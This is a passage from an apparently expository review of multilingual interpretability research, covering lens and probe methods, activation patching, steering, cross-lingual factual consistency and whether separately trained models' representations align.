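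where $\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_L,\Sigma_L)$ is the density at $h$ of a cluster with centre $\mu_L$ and spread $\Sigma_L$. If a model converted everything into English, the Spanish and Hindi states in its middle layers should fall into the English cluster.

Shani and Basirat found no sign that either of the two models they tested turns other languages into English first. On average, each language's cluster received about 10% of the probability for tokens from the other languages, and English received no more than most. They took this as evidence against a dominant language. But a probe that couldn't tell nine languages apart would give each of them one ninth, or 11%. When they assigned every token to its most probable cluster, between 41% and 93% of a language's tokens went to the right one, so the probe could tell the languages apart to some extent, but the 10% figure is still hard to interpret.

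The 98% step may be part of the problem, because it can make languages look mixed by discarding the dimensions that separate them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found that in many models, including all but the smallest BLOOM, this step keeps only two dimensions at the layer where languages seem to mix most. At such layers, a classifier identified the language no better than chance from the dimensions the step keeps, but with 96% to 99% accuracy from the ones it discards.

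### One state, three readings

Bayazit and colleagues applied all three methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. They repeated Wendler and colleagues' three tasks and added ordinary text, including 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. For the questions, they took states from around the middle of the text. With each lens, they generated short continuations from those states and used a separate classifier to identify the language. With the cluster probe, they computed which language's region the states were in.

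Between the middle of the network and the three-quarter mark, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the cluster probe did. In those layers, the cluster probe and the tuned lens already favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the cluster probe was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is about to write "eau" in a French sentence, and its hidden state is (1, 3). The first number represents the text's language, and the second represents the concept of water. The first number clusters around −2 for English and 2 for French, with a standard deviation of 1 in each language, while the second doesn't depend on the language. The output layer's vector is (0, 1) for "water" and (0.5, 0.5) for "eau". Later layers multiply the first number by four, and the tuned lens has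 learned to do the same.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | "water" scores 3, "eau" scores 2 | English, 73% |
| Tuned lens | "water" scores 3, "eau" scores 3.5 | French, 62% |
| Cluster probe | 3 from the English centre, 1 from the French | French, 98% |

These calculations are all correct. The logit lens measures which words the output layer would favour if the model stopped at that layer, and "water" scores higher because its vector lines up better with the concept. The cluster probe measures which language's usual states this state resembles. An English word ranks highest in some layers even though the model never translates anything.

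The same three results could also come from a model that forms the word "water" and stores it next to a marker for French. The example shows that an English reading doesn't require translation, but not which kind of model Llama-2 is.

OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English, shows this disagreement. The cluster probe separated its languages confidently at almost every layer, while the logit lens tended to indicate English. Bayazit and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus, a more multilingual model, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, and the two methods seldom identified the same language throughout this range. Later training to follow instructions made little difference, although the researchers had expected it to increase the English signal.

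Their comparison can't show which method is right, because there is no independent record of a model's internal language to check against. They also used the same 98% step as Shani and Basirat. That step could have produced some of the mixing that Bayazit and colleagues found in early and middle layers, but how much it affected the cluster results is uncertain, because Holmström and colleagues tested other models.

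### Less English with more balanced training

The methods agree more on how models compare. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between languages other than English, Llama-2-7B often gave English words a high probability along the way. Aya-23-8B did so less, and Apertus-8B less still. The cluster probe also found that Apertus's states almost never fell into the English region, though they sometimes fell into the region of another wrong language.

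*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports a similar contrast for Japanese. Llama-2 showed English in its middle layers, while Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Japanese, showed a noticeable amount of Japanese. In LLM-jp, which was trained on Japanese and English text, English was almost absent during copying and cloze tasks. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that when models begin to reason about English science questions, Qwen-3 shifts to English at earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese, including a version of Swallow.

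Multilingual processing therefore doesn't require an English stage. It is less clear how much of the change comes from the training text itself. Wendler and colleagues' copying results suggest that the English stage shrinks when a language has its own whole-word tokens, and models with more Japanese data may also have more Japanese tokens. The number of training languages doesn't explain everything either. Llama-3.1 and Mixtral both had plenty of French and German in their training data, but Schut and colleagues found more English forerunners in Mixtral.

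### English before content

These methods only read a model's states, but Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, changed them. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi into English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence.

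In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, it switched most outputs to English, and a state from the wrong sentence did this just as well as one from the right sentence. Copying the right sentence's state also transferred that sentence's content, but only from layer 17 on. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the switch to English also came before the transfer of content, but at different depths, and the separation was less sharp in Llama.

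Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as a default towards English. But the successful prompts asked for English output, so the copied state may have carried that request. English still seems to differ from other target languages. When the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24 and worked less often, in 44% of cases from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish.

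If models translated each sentence into English, the English signal and the content should arrive together. An English signal that arrives first and doesn't depend on the sentence looks more like a general tendency to produce English, which could explain some of what the logit lens detects. The test is only partial because Qian and Scherrer changed the state of a single token, and the content may have been present at other tokens much earlier.

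### An internal language and grounding

In models trained mostly on English, middle-layer states often favour English words over words in the output language. The popular claim that such models think in English also implies that the English words help produce the output, which reading the states can't establish. Experiments that change a concept and the output language separately are a better test.

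Neither answer would show whether the states are grounded. Even if Llama-2 turns "fleur" into "flower", something still has to connect "flower" to flowers, as with Harnad's learner and the bilingual dictionary. And a state that is equally close to "fleur", "flower" and "花" could still come entirely from how those three words occur in text. An English bias isn't evidence against grounding either, since a French gardener who has lived in London for years may think of "flower" before "fleur" and still be just as familiar with flowers.

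## Does the model use the shared representation when it answers?

A representation shared by two languages may not affect what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes as expected from what the representation supposedly encodes. Most of these tests use a short translation prompt and change the represented concept while keeping the languages the same.

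### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching takes two runs of the same model. In the first, the model processes a source prompt $S$, and the researchers save the hidden state of some token $i$ after layer $\ell$. In the second, it processes a target prompt $T$, and at layer $\ell$ they overwrite the state of a chosen token $k$ with the saved one:

$$h_{\ell,k}(T) \leftarrow h_{\ell,i}(S)$$

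The remaining layers continue from the altered state. If the output then reflects information found only in the source prompt, the saved state carried that information and the later layers used it. Steering instead adds a vector to the original state.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to find out when Llama-2-7B determines the output language and when it determines the concept. In one example, the source prompt is a request to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is a request to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state of the source prompt's last token into the target prompt, one layer at a time.

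| Layer | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬", Chinese for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for "lemon" |
| 17–31 | "libro", Italian for "book" |

In the middle band, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept, so the model seems to determine the language before the concept. The concept could still be tied to a language, though. For example, the model might store "Buch" as a German word and then use a German-to-Italian mechanism to translate it.

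*When Meanings Meet* illustrates the next experiment, which addresses this question. The target prompt gives five Estonian words with French translations and ends with "seelik", Estonian for "skirt". Normally the model should write "jupe". Two source prompts, one translating from Spanish into English and the other from Polish into Russian, each contain a word for "mill". The researchers save the states at the last token of each of these words, from a chosen layer onwards, and average them across the two prompts. They replace the states for "seelik" with these averages, and the model writes "moulin", French for "mill". The source prompts contain no French, so the model has combined the concept from the source prompts with the output language of the target prompt.

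The averaging matters because a state from a single language could work through a route specific to that language. Suppose instead that each state is the sum of a part $c$ for the concept and a part $z_L$ for the language. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c+z_{L_i}) = c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{L_i}$$

If two languages share a concept, averaging their representations of a word keeps the concept at full strength and dilutes the language-specific parts. For example, if Spanish is (4, 2, 0) and Polish is (4, 0, 2), where the first number stands for the concept, the average is (4, 1, 1). If the languages had separate representations, such as (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average would be (2, 2), which matches neither language's representation. Dumas and colleagues expected such a mixture to make translation worse.

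In their experiment, averaging the model's state over five language pairs made the right Chinese word more probable, and they found the same improvement in other models. Averaging over several prompts in a single language pair did not help, so noise reduction alone doesn't explain the gain. The model could also define the concept from an averaged state about as well as from the word itself.

One flaw in the test is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so the average included a state for the word the model had to produce. *When Meanings Meet* avoids this problem by leaving both target languages out of the average. A shared concept is the simpler explanation for the result, though it is conceivable that separate routes from German, Dutch and Spanish all ran at reduced strength and favoured the same Chinese word. The target prompt contained only French–Chinese examples, so it was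 unlikely to activate those routes.

### When the shared concepts appear

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues repeated the test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, copies of the model saved at different points in training. They used 256 noun pairs and averaged over dozens of language pairs (for example, 42 when the target prompt translated from French into English). The output language was English, Russian or Chinese. They compared the results with how often the model produced the same word in ordinary translation.

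From early in training, patching did at least as well as ordinary translation for most language pairs. The control used states from a task in which the model only copies English words. At first, these states worked best when the output was English. For Russian and Chinese output, they were no better than averages that contained no English. There is therefore little sign that the model first forms separate concepts for each language and merges them later.

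Patching can easily outperform ordinary translation when the model knows the input language poorly. EuroLLM's training data contained no Swahili, for example, but patching largely removes the need to understand the Swahili word. The model still has to produce the right word in the output language, and that language's share of the training data seems to matter. Patching helped most for English (half of the data for most of training), less for Chinese (3–4%) and least for Russian (2–3%). It also failed more often on rare words.

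The researchers then had native speakers examine the outputs, and some apparent gains were not better translations. The French word "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". In ordinary translation the model chose "avocado", which counted as an error. After patching, it wrote the expected "attorney". The average came from languages other than French, so it didn't share the French word's ambiguity. Similarly, the model copied French "tour" unchanged into English in ordinary translation but wrote "tower" after patching. The improvement Dumas and colleagues found may partly have the same cause.

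These cases are still encouraging evidence of shared meaning, because the patch carried one sense of a word rather than its spelling. The errors were more often partly right than completely wrong. Some were a more general word ("drink" for "liquor") or a related one ("dress" for "skirt").

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching replaces everything in a state at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to separate the parts of a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Few features are active at any one time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or an idea. They traced how active features influence one another and the output, then tested the resulting hypotheses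 by changing features in the original model.

When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness in all three languages. Other features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the parts labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram of every prompt, so the three computations were similar but not identical.

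| Part of the task | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | From antonym to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | From "small" to "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | From the prompt's language to another | The same answer in the new language |

The first two results are the most informative, because the new features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. If the model had a separate representation of "synonym" for each language, the English one should not have produced a suitable French word. However, the shared features for "large" tended to promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation.

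This is a detailed account of one very simple task. The researchers say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The method also misses changes in the model's attention patterns, and one link in this computation, between "opposite" and "large", seems to depend on such a change.

To see whether sharing is more general, they compared the features active anywhere in a paragraph with those active in its translation. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features, the overlap is

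$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Anthropic researchers used paragraphs on many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese, and unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend with size, since their training may also have differed.

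The overlap also grew with the length of the text, which could be an artefact. A meaningless feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens has about a 10% chance of appearing in a text of 10 tokens and a 95% chance in one of 300. With many such features, the expected overlap between two unrelated texts would rise from 5% to about 90%.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. Features tended to overlap more for last sentences than for first sentences, although the last sentences weren't longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the pattern was reversed. Features that merely accumulate or depend on position wouldn't produce this difference, so Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a richer representation as it reads. That seems right, but a clearer representation of the topic could be enough to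 produce the same pattern. Jermyn and Gurnee present the result as preliminary.

### Changing the language can change the answer

If language and content are separate, it should also be possible to change the language and leave the content alone. Srivastav found a language direction in Qwen 3.5-2B that does the first of these. Steering along it switched the output from English to Chinese, while steering along random directions of the same size did not.

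He also removed the direction from the states of Chinese prompts, using

$$h' = h-\big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)d$$

where $\mu$ is the average state at that layer. This had no effect in the early and middle layers, where the share of Chinese characters in the output stayed at 0.890. In the last layer it fell to 0.176, and the model mostly wrote English. So the direction can switch the language at many layers, but in most of them the model doesn't need it, presumably because other parts of the state also encode the language.

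Srivastav describes the steered texts as preserving meaning, but he measures only language, repetition and variety of wording, and some of his examples suggest that the meaning changes. One Chinese prompt concerns the Swedish Academy's attempts to reach Bob Dylan about the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Without steering, the output disputes part of the story but correctly states that Dylan won the prize. After steering towards English at layer 18, the output states that he never won it. A single example can't show how common such changes are, but it shows why the share of Chinese characters is a poor test of whether the content stays the same.

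### Shared tasks and grammar

A model also has to represent what it should do with a word. Researchers can isolate this as a function vector, which they extract from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. They shuffle the answers in the examples so that the task is no longer clear. They then restore the usual output of one attention head at a time and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raise this probability most.

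Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted function vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three small models. Adding the vector from a single language pair made the correct translation rank higher among the likely next words in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same for every language pair. Removing the vector's direction made translation worse in several languages but changed accuracy on other benchmarks by only one or two percentage points.

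This is good evidence for a shared translation mechanism, though not for equally good translation into every language. For the word "password" in Llama-3.2-3B, the vector raised the probability of the Spanish translation by 21 percentage points but the Chinese translation by only half a point. A word can also rise thousands of places in the model's ranking and still be far from the top.

Laiyk and colleagues cite related evidence on grammar from Brinkmann and colleagues, who found shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages, although sharing was weak for negation. Models may therefore share some parts of grammar more than others.

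### What these interventions leave open

Most of this evidence comes from single nouns in short, repetitive prompts. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts and note that they didn't test words like German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which many languages have no word for. The patching experiments on nouns don't test whether a model keeps track of who woke whom. Steering with sentiment or negation, as in the earlier experiments, goes beyond nouns but changes only one broad property of a text.

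Models may also answer questions differently from how they translate. When translating, Llama-2 determined the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts. So a model that translates "lemon" through shared concepts might not recall the capital of Canada in the same way.

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no text would produce. To change "opposite" to "synonym", Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their strength in a real synonym prompt, and the change only began to work at about four times. When Srivastav steered the last layers of his models, their output often became repetitive. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, even random directions sometimes changed the language. These results show how later layers can respond to an altered state,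 which may not be how they respond to ordinary ones. It helps to use random controls, to make the smallest change that works, and to study ordinary questions that a model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

### The same question, different answers

If a model used the same representation of a fact in every language, its answers should agree across languages, but they often don't. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) found that mBERT and XLM-R completed paraphrases of the same fact inconsistently in English, and even more inconsistently in 45 other languages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they often answered correctly in one language but not in another.

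For *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) built a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They measured consistency between two languages as the number of facts a model gets right in both, divided by the number it gets right in at least one. If a model knows 60 facts in English and 40 in Korean, with 30 in common, the score is 30/70, or 43%. The score partly reflects accuracy, since with these totals it could not exceed 40/60, and it doesn't count matching wrong answers as consistent. For Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M, consistency was lower for languages with non-Latin scripts.

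Wang and colleagues compared the states of Llama-2's last prompt token across languages for prompts about the same fact, facts of the same type with different answers (such as the capitals of Canada and Spain), and facts of different types. States for different types of fact became less similar from about layer 9, and states for different answers to the same type of question became less similar from layer 12. States for the same fact stayed similar until about layer 28 of 32. So in the middle layers, states for the same fact in different languages share something more specific than the topic or the type of question.

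The errors Wang and colleagues examined tended to arise after that point. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 had "Ottawa" as its top candidate in the middle layers, according to the logit lens, but then wrote the Chinese for "Toronto". They replaced the last layers with a linear map for each language, fitted on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. So for at least some questions, the state before the last layers contained enough information for the right answer, but the original last layers failed to use it.

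Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most failures began earlier in Llama-3.2-3B. They asked it for facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish and used the logit lens to check whether the right answer appeared in English along the way. As shares of all questions, their results come to:

| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 21% |
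| Correct English answer in the middle layers, wrong final answer | 17% |
| No correct English answer in the middle layers | 62% |

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues looked for errors on facts the model could recall in English, while the last row of this table may include facts the model couldn't recall in any language. The models and prompts also differed. Even when the English word doesn't appear in the logit lens, the model may have retrieved the fact in some other form.

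Lu and colleagues' interventions give better evidence that the model had some of the knowledge. They computed the average difference between the model's states when it translates a word and when it recalls a fact, and added this difference at layer 21. Where the right English answer had appeared, the model then gave the right final answer 68% of the time, up from 40%. At layer 3, they added a second vector, the average state from prompts with five worked examples, which made the right English answer appear more often. Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by almost 38 points in the weakest language.

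Neither vector was specific to a fact or a language, so they probably helped the model use knowledge it already had rather than supplying the missing answers. But putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than Lu and colleagues' vectors, so some of the original errors may have come from a prompt that didn't make the task clear enough rather than from a failure to connect languages.

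A model can also fail to reach the shared representation from the name in the question. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on recalling facts and translating the names in them. Across 136 language pairs, the consistency of a model's answers correlated with how well it translated the subject of the fact, at above 0.7 for every model. The correlation could arise because a model does both tasks better in the languages it handles well, but adding the subject's English name to the prompt also improved accuracy and consistency substantially. Where this helped, the model seems to have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from the name in the other language.

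*PolyFact* (2026) cites evidence that further training on parallel text can improve translation without improving the recall of facts across languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that letting models draw on several languages while they answer improved the performance of every model tested, and increased consistency by more than the gain in accuracy alone would explain. The models evidently had knowledge that they could recall in some languages but not in others.

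## Could languages line up because of text statistics alone?

A multilingual model learns all its languages with one set of parameters, which might be why translations end up with similar states. But representations can also match when two models have each learned from a single language. For *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word vectors, which ignore context, separately on English and Spanish news text. The vectors for the numbers one to five had much the same arrangement in both languages, apart from a rotation. The researchers used 5,000 word pairs to learn a linear map from English vectors to Spanish ones and tested it on 1,000 other words. With billions of words of training text, the Spanish vector nearest to the mapped English one belonged to the right translation 53% of the time. Names can't explain this result,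 because the researchers had removed them.

A rotation turns out to be enough, and finding it doesn't require a dictionary. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, trained a small network to tell rotated vectors of one language from vectors of the other, and adjusted the rotation until the network could no longer do it well. They then took the words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary. With those words' vectors as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, they computed the best-fitting rotation:

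$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I}\|WX-Y\|_F = UV^\top, \quad\text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = \text{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

On one English–Italian test, this found the right translation for 66.2% of words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

### How distances can fix a dictionary

The explanation starts with how often words occur together. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$, common training methods give vectors for which roughly

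$$w_i^\top w_j \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build their theory on this relation. Suppose the Spanish words for "air" and "lungs" occur together as often as the English ones, relative to their frequencies, and the same holds for every other pair of words. Then the dot products are the same in both languages, so the two sets of word vectors can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

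To see how this yields a dictionary, imagine four English words and four unknown words, P, Q, R and S, from another language. The only information is how far apart the vectors are within each language:

| Distance | English pair | Pair in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | air, lungs | Q, S |
| 2 | doctor, nurse | P, R |
| 3 | lungs, doctor | P, S |
| 4 | air, doctor | P, Q |
| 5 | lungs, nurse | R, S |
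| 6 | air, nurse | Q, R |

"Lungs" is in the pairs at distances 1 and 3, and S is the only unknown word that appears in both corresponding pairs. So S means "lungs", which makes Q "air", P "doctor" and R "nurse".

This fails if the pattern is symmetrical. Suppose that, in both languages, "doctor" were one unit closer to "nurse" and one unit further from "air" and "lungs". The distance from "air" to "lungs" would then equal that from "doctor" to "nurse", and the distance from "air" to "doctor" would equal that from "lungs" to "nurse". The right dictionary would still fit, but so would one that swaps "air" with "nurse" and "lungs" with "doctor".

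The months are a real example of near-symmetry. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and they proved that this arranges the vectors in a circle. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle look the same after a turn of one month, so we can't tell which point is January from the distances between them alone. We also need to know how the months relate to other words, such as "snow".

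Real languages match only approximately. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, compared the ten most frequent English nouns with their German translations and found that the words had different nearest neighbours in the two languages. They also tried Conneau and colleagues' method on more languages, and compared it with a method that starts from words with identical spelling:

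| Language pair | No starting dictionary (%) | Identical spellings as a start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 |

Despite the near-zero scores, a few known words are enough to find some structure that Greek and Finnish share with English. Without them, the search is fragile. When Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm from the English ones, accuracy fell from 82% to zero. A single rotation is also only an approximation, since *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best map varies between regions of the vocabulary.

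### Models that have read only one language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, asked whether the hidden states of whole language models line up in the same way. Their main models, the Goldfish family, share an architecture, but each has its own vocabulary and was trained on text in one language. The researchers compared all 36 pairs of models from nine languages, each model with 125 million parameters and about 1,000 MB of training text. They estimated that English made up at most 0.1% of the other languages' training text.

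They gave each model the FLORES sentences in its own language and averaged the token states of each sentence, with more weight on later tokens. They then computed CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of states arrange the same sentences. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 when they shuffled one language's sentences. Three other collections of parallel sentences gave similar gaps. When they compared individual words with their translations in context, CKA was lower, at 0.38 for translations and 0.03 after shuffling.

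CKA was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Across the 36 pairs, it fell as the difference in syntax grew (rank correlation −0.64). CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 MB to 1,000 MB, although the models trained on the two larger amounts were also bigger. The similarity doesn't require a shared architecture either. Five models of about a billion parameters, which different groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

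CKA ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't show how to convert one model's states into another's. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted a rotation for each language pair on about 4,000 parallel sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest state belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps came closer to the target states on average but matched fewer sentences to their translations, probably because they distorted the angles between sentences.

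Separately trained models can have similar arrangements, but the 0.2% suggests that joint training also puts them in the same coordinates. In the earlier retrieval tests, multilingual BERT's states matched most translations without a map.

### An English state in a German model

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use another model's states. For example, they gave the English model "The capital of France is" and the German model the same kind of sentence about another country. They took the English states for "France", applied the rotation they had already fitted, and used the results to replace the German model's states for the country in its sentence, from a chosen layer through the last. They repeated this for 870 combinations of countries.

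The patch raised the German model's probability for the capital of the country in the English sentence in 85% of cases. Patching in the German model's own states for that country did so in 98% of cases, and patching in random states with similar statistics did so in about 50%. English states without the rotation did worse than the random states. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the rotated states succeeded at least 66% of the time.

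Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure counts any increase in the probability of the other capital, even if the model would still give a different answer. They also chose the starting layer for each language partly by how well the rotated states did there. The comparison with random states still shows that the rotation carries usable information. That information may be only which country the sentence is about, with the German model supplying the capital from its own training. The rotation would then be a kind of dictionary for hidden states, which is still remarkable because the researchers had fitted it on whole sentences and never on this task.

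None of the models needed parallel data for training, but every comparison depended on translations. CKA needs them to determine which states to compare, and fitting the rotation also requires them. The patching experiment used no further translations but relied on the same rotation. Zhou and colleagues didn't try to find the rotation without parallel sentences, although Conneau and colleagues had done this for word vectors. So their experiments don't show that Harnad's learner, with only a Chinese dictionary and a Spanish one, could work out which words correspond.

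### The platonic representation hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues see their results as support for a broader idea. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. They treat texts and images as different projections of the same world. They argue that as a model learns more tasks, fewer representations suit all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find one that does. They acknowledge that this convergence is limited because text and images don't contain all the same information.

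Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each item $i$, they found the ten nearest captions in a language model, $N_A(i)$, and the ten nearest images in a vision model, $N_B(i)$, and computed the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}, \qquad k=10$$

Language models that predicted text better had internal representations more similar to those of vision models. If this reflects real convergence, it also bears on why languages line up, because images share no grammar or vocabulary with text.

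The overlap is small, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models, or between one and two neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. The overlap fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million items instead of 1,024. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, but in a large one, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. The researchers conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

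### What calibration removes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised a different problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Similarity scores such as CKA rise by chance when states have more dimensions. Researchers also often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. Larger models can therefore look more alike even if they aren't.

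Their remedy is to shuffle the captions many times and repeat the entire analysis each time, including the choice of the best pair of layers. The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the level that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With invented numbers, the correction could work like this:

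| Language model | Best raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap, which has a much lower chance level. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry.

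In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible network, then counted the links the two networks shared. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. When they also required the shared neighbours or links to be similar distances apart in both models, the scores dropped sharply and the growth flattened. They concluded that models agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

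The new measure may be less global than it looks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of those the two models shared.

Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can produce the loss of global convergence. The layers whose states vary along the most dimensions tend to set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. If the threshold grows faster than the best real score, as in the invented example, the trend reverses. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85, though that family had only three sizes. In all four families they tested, the trend kept its direction when they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the states as Huh and colleagues had. Normalising the states differently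 could reverse it even without a search over layers. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

Little of this weakens Zhou and colleagues' main result, because they compared models of similar size at a fixed layer and reported the shuffled baseline. With 0.17 as the threshold, the formula would lower their 0.78 to 0.73. Koepke and colleagues' objection is more relevant, since a high CKA could come mostly from broad topics. The retrieval result is harder to explain that way, though it has the same limits as the earlier retrieval tests.

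### A common world or similar use

Mikolov and colleagues thought word vectors line up across languages because languages share concepts "grounded in the real world", such as a cat being smaller than a dog. On this view, English and Spanish writers describe the same things, and models recover some of the structure of those things from the text.

Languages may line up only because people use them in similar ways. Søgaard and colleagues quote an earlier argument by Barone, who expected word statistics to match if people use their languages to convey similar information in similar contexts. This argument doesn't require the information to be true. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the platonic hypothesis on related grounds, arguing that convergence may show only a shared statistical structure in the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models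 share semantic structure but likewise argues that inferring an underlying reality from it is unmotivated.

The two readings are hard to separate because the world shapes how people use words. People write about snow in January partly because it snows in January. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle of months largely survived in word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear. The time of year is a real feature of the world, but if English and Spanish fantasy writers used the same invented calendar consistently, its months could form matching circles too.

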